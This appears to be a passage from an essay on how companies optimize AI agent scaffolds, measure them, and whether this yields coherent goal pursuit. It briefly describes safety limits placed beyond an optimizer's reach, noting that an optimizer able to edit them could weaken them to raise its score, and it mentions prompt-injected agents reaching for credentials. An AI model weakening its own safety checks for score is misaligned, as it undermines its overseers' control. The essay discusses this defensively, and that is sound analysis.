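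Frequent software updates leave little time for optimization. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, 70% of regulated companies updated their agents' software at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated ones. A team that ran one full evaluation per weekday, as JP Morgan does, could complete about 65 in three months. If each evaluation covered 89 tasks, the team would have fewer than 6,000 attempts in total. Reliably detecting a one-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 18,000 attempts per version.

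Separate measures for each part have a similar effect. When users complained that Anthropic's research agent missed easy-to-find information, its developers couldn't tell whether the search queries, the choice of sources or the tools were at fault. According to *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), they solved this by recording each step of the agent's runs. This is a practical answer to the credit assignment problem, but it leads developers to repair one part at a time. Cursor also sets an expected error rate for each tool with each model. If different teams own those parts, each team can improve its own numbers without checking how the other parts are affected.

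Different companies can also own different parts of an agent. Anthropic redesigned its hosted agents so that the log of a run, the control code and the environment where code runs can each fail or be replaced separately, partly because customers wanted to connect Claude to their own private clouds. No single optimizer would normally have access to all of those parts.

Finally, companies put some safety limits where the score can't affect them. Anthropic keeps passwords and access tokens outside the environment where Claude's code runs, so the agent can't reach them even if an attacker's text persuades it to try. Other teams give their agents read-only access or require a person to approve each action. If an optimizer can't edit these limits, it can't weaken them to raise the score, and the same is true of Barrington's separately trained vetoer.

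### What pulls the parts together

Some companies do measure the result of the whole loop. Cursor tracks the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code that is still in the customer's project after a fixed time. It also uses a language model to look for signs of dissatisfaction in users' replies. Heule and Katz use these measures to compare versions of the scaffold on live users. In one such test, a more expensive model for summarizing the history made almost no difference, so they dropped it.

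A company with a popular product can detect much smaller improvements than a benchmark can. Suppose that 10% of conversations contain a dissatisfied follow-up, and that a new version lowers this to 9.69%, a relative drop of 3.13%. Detecting the change 80% of the time takes about 140,000 conversations per version. Few research optimizers could collect that many, but a company with millions of users can do so quickly. Small conflicts that survive a search on 89 tasks could therefore be visible in live use, if they affect what users do.

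Customers also choose between whole products. They can't easily tell whether a failure came from the model or the scaffold. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a June 2026 article on Composer 2.5, cites an index of coding agents that doesn't separate the two either, because it ranks combinations of model and product. Successful designs also spread, much as *Scaffolded LLMs* predicted for open-source code. Heule and Katz say that other coding agents have adopted many of Cursor's techniques for letting a model fetch its own context. But this selection is slow and has few variants to choose from, and customers also care about price and familiarity.

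Training a model inside its scaffold is a stronger force, because each then fits the other. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses one scaffold for all its Codex products. What a model learns in that scaffold is therefore useful in all of them. The result can resemble the two modules that had to agree on prose or tables. A model trained on patches works well with a scaffold that supplies a patch tool, and changing only one of them makes the agent worse. The two fit together better than parts from separate suppliers, but they may also be stuck with an inferior format.

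### Why this evidence can't establish coherence

Surveys and engineering posts are good evidence of who changes a scaffold, which parts they change and what they measure. But all of these measures, such as pass rate, can improve without the agent pursuing goals more coherently, so these sources are poor evidence of coherence.

Close supervision makes it harder to judge whether an agent pursues goals coherently. If a person steps in before the tenth step, nobody sees that the planner and checker would have spent fifty steps undoing each other's work. An agent with a fixed sequence of tasks has few opportunities to show either conflicting priorities or a consistent goal, and its steady behaviour may come entirely from the people who wrote the sequence. These limits may be loosening, since Lopopolo reports that single Codex runs regularly last more than six hours.

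Companies could use records they already keep to measure conflict between the parts of a deployed scaffold. Cursor, for example, runs different versions of its scaffold side by side and has an agent search its logs for new problems every week. It could also count how often one part reverses another's work in each version, on tasks of similar length. However, only separate tests of each part could show whether the parts share priorities.
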